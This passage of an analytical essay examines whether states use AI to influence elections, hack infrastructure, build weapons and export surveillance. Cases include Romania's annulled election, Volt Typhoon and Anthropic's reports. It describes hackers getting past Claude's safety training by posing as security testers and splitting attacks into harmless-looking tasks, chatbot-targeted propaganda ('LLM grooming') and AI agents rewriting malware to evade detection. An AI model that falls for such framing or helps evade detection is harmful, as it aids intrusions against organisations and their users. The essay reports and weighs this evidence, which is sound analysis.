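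In an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson contrast GoLaxy with older, cruder operations that probably had limited impact, and say "those days are over". The GoLaxy documents are good evidence that a firm close to the Chinese state wants to run more sophisticated operations and has worked on the tools. They are much weaker evidence that the tools work, because a company has a strong incentive to exaggerate when describing its own product. The campaign against Takaichi, which started two months after the essay, also used AI, but its videos had single-digit views.

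### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some Russian propaganda may be meant for machines to read. The "Pravda network" is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in February 2025 that the network's purpose was "LLM grooming", which means filling the internet with a claim so that chatbots learn it in training or find it when they search the web.

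NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of cases, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They think chatbots cite these sites because there is little reliable information on a subject, not because Russia has successfully manipulated the chatbots.

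The two tests used different questions and different sets of chatbots, so both figures could be accurate. NewsGuard started from stories it knew the network was pushing, which is a good way to find a weakness. Neither test measured how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary political conversations. That rate is probably much lower, because few people ask about these stories. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the risk is greatest for obscure subjects and small countries that few reliable outlets cover.

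### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most serious case so far. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate little known a few weeks earlier, won the first round on 24 November with nearly 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days after the vote, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had promoted Georgescu through thousands of accounts on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram, according to the Associated Press (2024).

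Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential election less than two days before the run-off, and four days after validating the first round. According to Hit 96.7's *Romanian top court annuls presidential election result*, the judges relied on declassified documents and cited vote manipulation, and Russia denied interfering. The court also found breaches of campaign finance rules. In its ruling, it mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but did not specify which content AI had made.

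The public evidence of Russian involvement was thin at the time. Even the Polish Institute of International Affairs, which saw the affair as proof that Russia was able and willing to interfere, wrote in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* that Russia had "possibly" supported Georgescu's campaign.

The case became stronger in September 2025, when Romania's general prosecutor, Alex Florența, said Russia had influenced the election through a large-scale hybrid campaign (Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025)). According to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election*, a network of more than 2,000 Facebook pages, along with channels on Telegram, TikTok and YouTube, allegedly attracted people receptive to anti-government messages, then switched to promoting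 Georgescu close to polling day. The prosecutor's findings are far more specific than the intelligence released in 2024, but they are not a court verdict.

Much less is known about the role AI played. The prosecutor described bots and trolls, but both were in use for years before chatbots could write their posts. TikTok uses AI to choose which videos people see, and the campaign seems to have exploited this well. But that AI belonged to TikTok, so Russia would not have needed any of its own.

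It is also unclear whether the campaign changed the result. Green European Journal points out that neither the court's ruling nor the prosecutor's report shows how the interference altered it. Georgescu may have had plenty of genuine support from voters fed up with the main parties. Critics in Romania and the Trump administration condemned the annulment, and the court's president was still defending it in April 2026 (Romania Insider, *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*, 2026). Prosecutors have also investigated Georgescu for complicity in an attempted coup, a separate matter from the online campaign.

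Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from running, and elected the pro-European Nicușor Dan. Any Russian attempt to get a friendly president elected therefore failed, but the annulment of the earlier vote may have suited Russia if its main aim was to make Romanians distrust their elections.

### Elections since then

In August 2025, a month before Moldova's parliamentary election, the main Rybar user asked ChatGPT to write comments about an article that accused Germany of building an influence network in the country. OpenAI found three of the comments on Telegram. Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority.

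Two weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, an unknown account on X posted two fake videos that made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian group that often films real actors and uses AI to change their faces. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a network of 15 apparent bots shared the post at once, and that about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos. One video had about 857,000 views within a day.

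The candidate was apparently James Talarico of Texas. Steinfeld's *Welche Rolle spielen Desinformationen vor den US-Midterms?* names him as the target of two Storm-1516 videos. Talarico won. Democrats also won across the country, as many polls had predicted.

Most of the other foreign campaigns reached fewer people. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Russian operation Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts, but it also targeted Israel and the coming French elections.

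Taiwan held local elections on 28 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) reports that the government counted more than 2.5 million "controversial" online messages from China in the first nine months of the year, about 48 percent more than the year before. This count doesn't measure how many people read the messages. Police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by mid-November, 145 of which involved Taiwanese suspects. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the disinformation came from China, because the people behind it hide their locations. Beijing rejects accusations that it tried to undermine trust in the elections.

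Taiwan's 2026 local elections are poor evidence either way about Chinese influence, because people voted mostly on local issues. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing detests, won 10 of the 22 cities and counties, twice as many as in 2022. The Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, won 11 and held Taipei (Wu 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). The loser in Taipei, Puma Shen, had campaigned under Chinese sanctions, but the city is a Kuomintang stronghold anyway.

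### Has AI content decided an election?

Nobody has shown that AI content from a foreign state decided a national election. Sceptics argue that this is because most of these campaigns reached few real people, and those that reached more had to compete with everything else voters saw. In the midterms, American campaigns and their supporters spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements. Republicans sponsored most of these and lost badly. They might have lost by more without the advertisements, but a foreign state with a few hundred fake accounts would be unlikely to do much better.

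Researchers only know about the operations they catch, which may be the clumsy ones. The Chinese official who wanted help against Takaichi described colleagues running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no AI company can watch them. Detection in the United States has also weakened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration has scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that the targets of interference often have reasons to keep quiet about it, and other operations may become known only much later.

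Effects are also hard to measure, because no one can rerun an election without the propaganda for comparison. Some elections are so close that a tiny effect would be enough to change the result. In the first round in Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, and only the top two advanced to the run-off.

These replies are good reasons to think that a foreign campaign could tip a close election, or might already have done so unnoticed. They are weaker arguments for large hidden effects. A campaign can hide its sponsor more easily than it can hide an audience of millions, except perhaps in private messaging apps. A large effect should also produce results that surprise pollsters, which happened in Romania's first round but not in the midterms. Romania therefore deserves more weight than all the campaigns with a few dozen views, even though AI's role there is so uncertain.

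### From a vote to a government

Even if Russia did put Georgescu in first place and he had gone on to win the run-off, Russia would still have been far from controlling Romania. The president shares power with a government that depends on parliament, and Romania belongs to the European Union and NATO. To give Russia control, Georgescu would have had to take orders from Moscow, not just benefit from its help or share some of its opinions. He would also have had to keep obeying once he was in office and no longer needed the TikTok accounts. Voters could have replaced him after five years.

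A president elected with a foreign state's help could take over the courts and rig the next election, perhaps with that state's help again. Swinging one election could then be the first step towards capturing a government. But the later steps would depend on loyal officials, police and money, and persuading voters would matter less and less.

Most of the operations described here seem to have had smaller aims than taking control of a government. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked foreign propaganda for years, told KPBS that Russia's main concern is Ukraine. If Americans turned against helping Ukraine, Russia would gain a great deal without choosing another country's government. Taiwanese police think much of the false content from abroad is meant to make people doubt their government and democracy.

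Rybar's plans for Africa went further. A user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team that would build a network of local agents and organise large events. Another prompt was about inflaming protests in Madagascar. The most expensive project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of this happened. A small, poor state would be far more vulnerable to such a plan than the United States or Japan, but people in the country would have done most of the work, and ChatGPT's role was to edit the sales pitch.

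## State hacking and military operations that have used AI

Hackers and soldiers can pressure a government without winning over its voters. Groups linked to China, Russia and Iran now use AI for parts of this work, but the most alarming case so far seems to have needed very little AI.

### Volt Typhoon

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to another country's computer systems for possible later sabotage. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries described the group's methods in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They reported that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport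 and water providers on the American mainland and in US territories, including Guam, and had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years.

The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing for sabotage, because it did not behave like spies. Once the hackers had working passwords, they did almost nothing except look around and periodically steal the latest passwords to keep their access. They also tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment, sometimes by trying the manufacturer's default passwords. In one confirmed case, they had got into one control system and could have moved to a second. Such access could let them tamper with server-room cooling or with energy and water controls.

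The accusation that Volt Typhoon was planning sabotage rests on a fairly strong inference from which systems the hackers targeted and how little they took. China denies it. Long-term access to a network isn't enough to show that hackers are planning sabotage, because they may be using it for espionage. CISA (2025) and its partners later described another set of Chinese hackers, overlapping with a group called Salt Typhoon, who kept long-term access to networks around the world for that purpose.

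AI probably had little to do with it. Access that was at least five years old in February 2024 began by early 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The hackers typed their own commands and mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' machines, which gave antivirus software little to detect. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside normal working hours. They could discover new software flaws themselves, but they often got in through known flaws, using attack code that anyone could download.

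Volt Typhoon is therefore better evidence of China's aims than of AI's contribution. It shows that a state can get into a rival's infrastructure without leading in AI. The hackers studied each organisation closely and adapted their methods to it. Few people can do that, so AI could still expand this kind of operation.

### Taiwan or Washington?

The evidence best fits preparation for a war over Taiwan. The American agencies expected China to use the access in "a major crisis or conflict with the United States". Guam has large American air and naval bases and is far closer to Taiwan than the American mainland is. Cutting off Guam's water, power or communications would slow any American attempt to help Taiwan. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower, which makes sense if China mainly wants to hamper the country most likely to fight for Taiwan.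 Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that many experts also see pre-positioning as a way to disrupt critical services in a military conflict.

China might also hope that fear of blackouts would keep the United States out of a war. But a threat only deters people who know about it, and Volt Typhoon tried to stay hidden, even deleting logs of its activity. The access may have become more of a deterrent since the US government exposed it, although exposure also helps defenders remove it.

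None of this is evidence of a plan to control the US government. The agencies don't describe any demand about who should govern the United States or what its government should decide. To control a government through sabotage, a state would have to make demands and be able to repeat the damage if the government refused. But each attack would help defenders find the access the hackers had used, and would give a nuclear-armed country a strong reason to retaliate rather than obey.

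Beijing claims the right to govern Taiwan. If sabotage in Guam and California delayed American help long enough for an invasion to succeed, China would take control of the government in Taipei. Volt Typhoon is quite good evidence that China is preparing to stop the United States from protecting another country, though it is poor evidence that China could take over the US government.

### AI agents that break into networks

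In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

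The hackers got around Claude's safety training by pretending to work for cybersecurity companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start an attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

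Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several per second. The figure is a share of the effort, so it doesn't show how successful the operation would have been without people. Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything it told them.

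Outsiders can't verify much of this. The report contains no network addresses, malware samples or similar traces that other companies could look for in their own systems, and some security researchers criticised it for that. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group, which is weaker than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic also had something to gain from the story, because it campaigns for tighter chip controls on China and the report recommends AI for cyber defence. But a company doesn't usually volunteer that its product helped someone break into government agencies.

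The evidence from 2026 is better, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes technical traces for several cases. The most serious state case involved a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone makers. In part of the operation, the operator broke into companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic, and tried to infect the devices of people with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same method two months earlier, so the evidence for it doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

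In this case AI also helped the attackers evade detection. Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the hackers to write something new. This operator had AI agents that checked whether security products could detect the malware and rewrote it until they couldn't. People mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions.

Another group in the same report, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, used AI agents to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network devices. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. But it isn't clear that this was a state operation. Two of the members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their AI agents probed foreign governments, but the members themselves hacked only victims in China. CyberScoop's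 *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* treats the case as evidence that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill.

By October 2026 Chinese hackers were running similar operations without an American model. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group linked to China. The group used an AI hacking tool called Artex and relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. It attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included the foreign ministry, presidency and prime minister's office of one European country. CrowdStrike, the security company that discovered the campaign, said people hacking by hand enter up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500.

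CrowdStrike says that about 140 of the targets were compromised, including cases in which it has only moderate confidence that the attack worked. It confirmed that the hackers took further action inside the networks of nine organisations, such as installing a hidden way back in. Nine is a better starting point than 140 for estimating how much useful access the campaign gained, though it is still a lot for 11 days.

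In December, US officials told the *New York Times* that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex to get into several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Khaleej Times, which relayed the report in *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), adds that Beijing denies such allegations. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) also lists the Department of Agriculture as a victim. So far, nobody has published the technical evidence for this suspicion.

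### What spying can and can't do

As far as anyone has shown, these operations were all espionage. Espionage can help a state capture another government, since reading a prime minister's messages may give it material for blackmail or reveal which ministers it could recruit and how far the government would go in a crisis. But states have stolen each other's secrets for centuries, and this has rarely let them choose each other's governments. There are no reports that the hackers in the 2025 and 2026 cases used what they stole to coerce an official.

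They also didn't need a lead in AI. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, in the period covered by its September report. Vapor Panda mainly used a Chinese model, when Chinese models trailed American ones by several months. Criminals are doing similar things. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers are moving to using AI on an industrial scale. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the first attack Google found that exploited an unknown flaw with code apparently developed by AI came from a criminal who planned to use it on many victims. If so many groups can do this, AI-assisted hacking is a serious security problem, but not an advantage unique to the leading state.

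Speed may also make hackers easier to detect. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years by doing very little. CrowdStrike published its report on Vapor Panda's campaign 12 days after the attacks began, and had already recovered transcripts of a human operator instructing the agents in Chinese. One comparison isn't enough to establish a pattern, since researchers never see the AI-assisted operations that stay hidden. Hackers could also tell their agents to work slowly. But keeping access for years requires different things from stealing as much as possible in a fortnight, and so far the public evidence on AI comes from campaigns that look more like quick theft.

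### If China had built Mythos first

In *2028*, Anthropic discusses a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws by itself and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one did, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

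Ding disputes much of *2028*, but in ChinAI he concedes that there is "some validity" to this claim. Chinese regulations require some companies to report software flaws to the government, and might oblige an AI laboratory to share the flaws its model found. Ding cites a study that found the regulations vague about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be. According to the study, the ministry in charge may not be able to handle the number of reports, and Chinese researchers still help disclose flaws publicly.

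The doubts about this regulation are reasonable, but Beijing wouldn't need to rely on it. No independent court could stop the CCP from ordering a company to hand over a model, and the party would be unlikely to overlook a company that had just built the world's best hacking tool. The argument is weaker in its assumptions that a Chinese laboratory would build such a tool first, which hasn't happened yet, and about what the state would gain from it.

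Many of Volt Typhoon's victims were vulnerable for mundane reasons. In one confirmed case, the hackers probably got in through an unpatched firewall, and they hid their traffic by sending it through old home and office routers that the manufacturers no longer supported. A model that finds unknown flaws is less valuable against a target that hasn't fixed the known ones. It would help more against well-defended networks, such as those of the armed forces or the largest companies, which a state that wanted to cripple the United States in a war would also want to break into.

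A short lead could also have lasting effects. If China had a model like Mythos to itself for six months, its hackers could break in through flaws the model found before American companies got an equivalent and began to find and fix the same flaws. Fixing a flaw doesn't remove hackers who have already used it to get in, and Volt Typhoon has shown that they can stay for years. This is probably the best version of Anthropic's argument, because it doesn't require China to stay ahead for long.

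Defenders also benefit from such models, as the Firefox repairs showed, and Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more. But browser makers are close to the ideal case, because they have skilled programmers and can send a repaired version to most of their users within days. A small water company may have no security staff and may run equipment that can't be updated without shutting it down. CISA notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organisations with limited cybersecurity that served larger organisations or important locations. Such organisations often lack the staff to install fixes, and a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't solve that problem.

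The first model of this kind, Anthropic's Mythos, was American. So if first access gives a government the power to enter other countries' infrastructure, the United States had that opportunity in 2026. Anthropic used Mythos to help companies repair their software, and it sees this as a reason to want American companies to lead. The Chinese government might see only the capability. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to a Gatling gun that the other side had mounted while China was still sharpening its swords.

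Even in the counterfactual, China would have been able to do more of what Volt Typhoon was already doing, which could be extremely damaging in a war. To control a large country's government this way, China would still have to find a threat that the country would rather submit to than fight.

### Military AI in China and Russia

Anthropic says in *2028* that the Chinese military is already buying commercial Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. The paper gives no figures for how many systems the military has bought or how well they work. Purchases and tenders are good evidence of what an army wants, but an army can buy software for a drone swarm and still be years away from a swarm that works under radio jamming.

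Anthropic's September report describes a few projects in more detail, because the people involved were using Claude. In one, a researcher in China whose account had links to institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. The software worked out which radars, missile sites and command posts to suppress first, and how to assign jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and Patriot missile batteries.

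This is some of the most direct evidence that someone close to the Chinese military is using frontier AI to prepare for an attack on another government. But the software is a simulation on one researcher's computer, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any Chinese unit uses it. Every serious army also plans for wars that it may never fight. A second user in China had Claude help write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a defensive system to intercept torpedoes, apparently to win a contract with the Chinese navy. The system existed mostly on paper.

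The Chinese military may also depend on American AI without meaning to. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and the data that reached Claude included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. If this is right, some apparent Chinese military use of Chinese models was really use of an American one, and an American company could see it.

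Anthropic found a small team in Russia using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team trained an image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine, with categories for "enemy" and "friendly". The design let an AI model on the drone choose a target, including a person, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The team loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm in simulation. Anthropic believes the team members were freelancers rather than state employees. They claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

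The case is weak evidence about what the Russian army already flies, since an army doesn't need an American chatbot to build its drones. Ding doubts the hype about AI in this war's drones and points out that engineers still have many problems to solve before armies can use AI drones on a large scale. Russia evidently thinks the technology is worth stealing, since hackers whom Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

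Writing the software is also only part of making a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as engineers, with one writing guidance software for a rocket, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The group then fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. AI had replaced some of the engineers that a poor armed group would struggle to hire, but the group still had to build the rocket and make it fly straight.

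### The seizure of Venezuela's president

The closest known case of a state using AI while removing a foreign leader involves a democracy. In January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that the US military had used Claude in the operation. Claude's role remained unclear, and could have been anything from summarising documents to something much closer to the fighting. The United States had removed foreign leaders long before it had AI, so the model may have made no difference to the outcome.

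The case matters to critics of the usual threat model because that model predicts danger from authoritarian states in particular. In this case the United States, the country with the best AI, used force against another country's ruler, apparently with a frontier model somewhere in the process. This suggests that military strength and a willingness to intervene abroad are better warning signs than a government's record of repressing its own people, though it doesn't make China or Russia any less dangerous. Seizing a president also falls short of capturing a government, because someone else then governs the country, and the state that sent the soldiers still has to get that person to do what it wants.

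## Exports of surveillance technology and dependence on foreign AI

A state might also slowly gain leverage over a foreign government by selling it technology that the government comes to depend on. Concerns about this usually start with facial recognition, which Chinese companies sell around the world.

### Who buys Chinese facial recognition

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) list 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Trade statistics have no category for AI, so the researchers began with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report. They then used software to search company websites and the news for more deals, and checked the results by hand. Because the Carnegie report might have covered a biased selection of companies, they also worked through 2,878 surveillance firms listed in a financial database.

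China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed closely by the United States with 215. The two countries differed more in who their customers were. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones.

Those averages could mislead, because autocracies tend to be poorer and China might sell them more of everything. The researchers therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in 16 categories of other advanced goods, allowing for the buyer's economic size and distance from the seller. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, beyond any difference in the other goods. For American surveillance AI, the difference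 was close to zero.

The timing of the sales hints at the buyers' motives. Beraja and colleagues counted protests, threats, violence and other signs of unrest in news reports. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. They found no such rise in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. The estimates for surveillance AI are imprecise, however. The simplest falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those with more controls only just pass it.

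Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more surveillance technology from China during unrest. One of the 21 heaviest buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government tightening its control may buy surveillance technology and weaken elections at the same time. They don't claim that the cameras damaged the elections. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is even less certain.

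### Does China push or do buyers pull?

A correlation between autocracy and imports of Chinese surveillance technology could arise in two ways. Beijing may use subsidies and diplomacy to supply the technology to friendly autocrats. Or autocrats may look for a way to control crowds and find that Chinese companies have the most suitable product, because China's police gave those companies contracts and data. Sales figures would be consistent with either explanation.

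The link with unrest favours the second explanation, although it could also arise if Beijing hurries to help friendly rulers in trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology, but they couldn't test whether the Chinese government quietly subsidises sales to autocracies.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied 153 foreign projects by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. Large and poor countries received more, as did countries already receiving Chinese aid. Once they controlled for such factors, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get the projects. Most of the money went on communications equipment rather than facial recognition, which may explain why the two studies disagree about autocracies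 and aid.

Huawei's equipment can cost 30 percent less than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies, and China's Exim Bank lends to buyers on easy terms. The Chinese state therefore does promote these sales, but the discounts attract democracies too. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, had been less centrally directed than official statements suggest. *The Beijing Effect*, an article on the same programme, argues that governments in emerging economies ask for Chinese-built networks and copy Chinese data rules because they want control over their own data.

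Surveillance equipment mainly protects a ruler from his own people, so it may make him harder for any foreign state, including China, to replace. It helps China take control of his government only if he can't run the equipment without China, and he can become dependent in this way even if he asked for the equipment himself.

### Does the technology bring repression with it?

Anthropic fears that Chinese AI infrastructure could spread abroad while authoritarian governments automate repression. In ChinAI, Ding objects that it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He sees this as technological determinism, the belief that a technology has the same political effects wherever it goes. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare such fears to the old American hope that the internet would free China, Russia and Iran.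 Yoo and Mueller expect a state-controlled internet to increase repression only where governments have already embraced authoritarianism.

*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) examines New IP, an internet protocol that Huawei proposed at a United Nations agency. Critics called it a plan to build censorship into the internet itself. Mueller and Yoo reply that China already censors its internet effectively without New IP, and that economic motives are an equally plausible explanation. The proposal failed when other states objected. Mueller and Yoo's argument is a good reason not to assume that every Chinese export has a political purpose. But the paper covers internet standards rather than AI, and it provides little evidence about what a police force does with a camera network.

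Carter and Carter tested the effects more directly. For each country that received Huawei technology, they used data from countries without it to estimate how much repression there would otherwise have been. They then compared that estimate with experts' ratings of actual repression. In autocracies, the technology increased internet filtering, internet shutdowns and the monitoring of social media by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of the gap. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

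The effect sizes are rough, because Huawei keeps many contracts secret and the experts were rating things that governments try to hide. But neither general growth in internet access nor other kinds of Chinese aid had the same effect.

Yoo and Mueller seem to be right about democracies, while Anthropic's fear is reasonable for people who already live under an autocrat. Either view could be right about countries in between. Costa Rica, a strong democracy, was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei technology. When its president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he closed the unit. Zambia also had an elected government, but Huawei engineers reportedly helped its security forces intercept journalists' messages, track the journalists down and arrest them.

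Carter and Carter also cite fieldwork in which Steven Feldstein, who wrote the Carnegie report, found that several governments had imported surveillance tools and then struggled to use them. In Uganda, Huawei engineers shared an office with the police and helped them spy on the opposition leader Bobi Wine. A police force that needs a foreign company's engineers to run its spyware depends on that company in a way that a buyer of rifles does not depend on the seller.

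### How a supplier could use dependence

China may want this kind of dependence. CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism* says that China aims to make more of the world dependent on Chinese technology and to rely less on foreign companies itself. Carrozza's *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from Chinese-language texts. But China would need a way to turn dependence into pressure before it could control another government's decisions.

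The most obvious way for a supplier to use its leverage is to withdraw the service. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, though he gives no example of a company doing this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut out a foreign customer almost at once, but a model that the customer has downloaded keeps working. China's many open-weight models therefore give it less leverage than American companies have with closed ones. Customers can also modify open-weight models, as the American company Perplexity did when it offered a version of DeepSeek-R1, since withdrawn, with the censorship trained out.

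Phone networks and cameras would keep running for a while if the supplier stopped repairs and updates. Replacing them could take years in Africa, where Huawei may account for as much as 70 percent of the telecoms network. A government threatened with a cut-off might well concede on a tax or a vote at the United Nations. It would be much less likely to let the supplier choose its ministers, and each cut-off would give other customers a reason to switch suppliers.

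A company that maintains a network may be able to log in from abroad and secretly watch, alter or disable it. This resembles Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning, except that the victim pays for the installation. A supplier could also hide behaviour in an AI model it sells. Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect internet traffic. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and they had been used for censorship in at least 18 of them. The findings do not show that Beijing can operate the equipment.

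A supplier could also collect data. ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, helped Venezuela create an identity card that records people's voting, party membership, finances and medical history, and provided the database's servers. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the database could search it for officials to blackmail or recruit. Carter and Carter describe the Venezuelan government using the card against its own citizens, but they don't describe China using it against that government.

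Debt is probably the weakest source of pressure at present, because the sums are small. The median Huawei transfer was worth $1.2 million. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, of which $300 million was a credit to a state-owned phone company. That is too little for a lender to dictate to a country of Indonesia's size. AI data centres cost far more than cameras, so debt could matter more for a small, poor country that borrows to build one.

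Showing that a supplier has used this dependence to control a government would require a documented case in which the supplier made a demand and the government changed its decision as a result. Neither Beraja and colleagues nor Carter and Carter looked for such a case, because they were studying what governments do to their own citizens. In Uganda and Zambia, the supplier helped the government do what it already wanted to do.

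According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for advanced American models and a huge data centre project. Access to AI did change a government's policy in this case, but the supplier was American, and the policy concerned technology rather than who governs the country. The Emirates also bargained from a strong position because it had money and energy to offer.

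### Dependence on American AI

The United States could use the same kinds of leverage, and it has far more computing power to withhold. Chatham House notes that European Union countries talk about sovereignty but depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even while the US military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran. A foreign customer would have far less power over the company than the US government has. And a government willing to punish an AI company in a contract dispute might also order it to cut off an ally.

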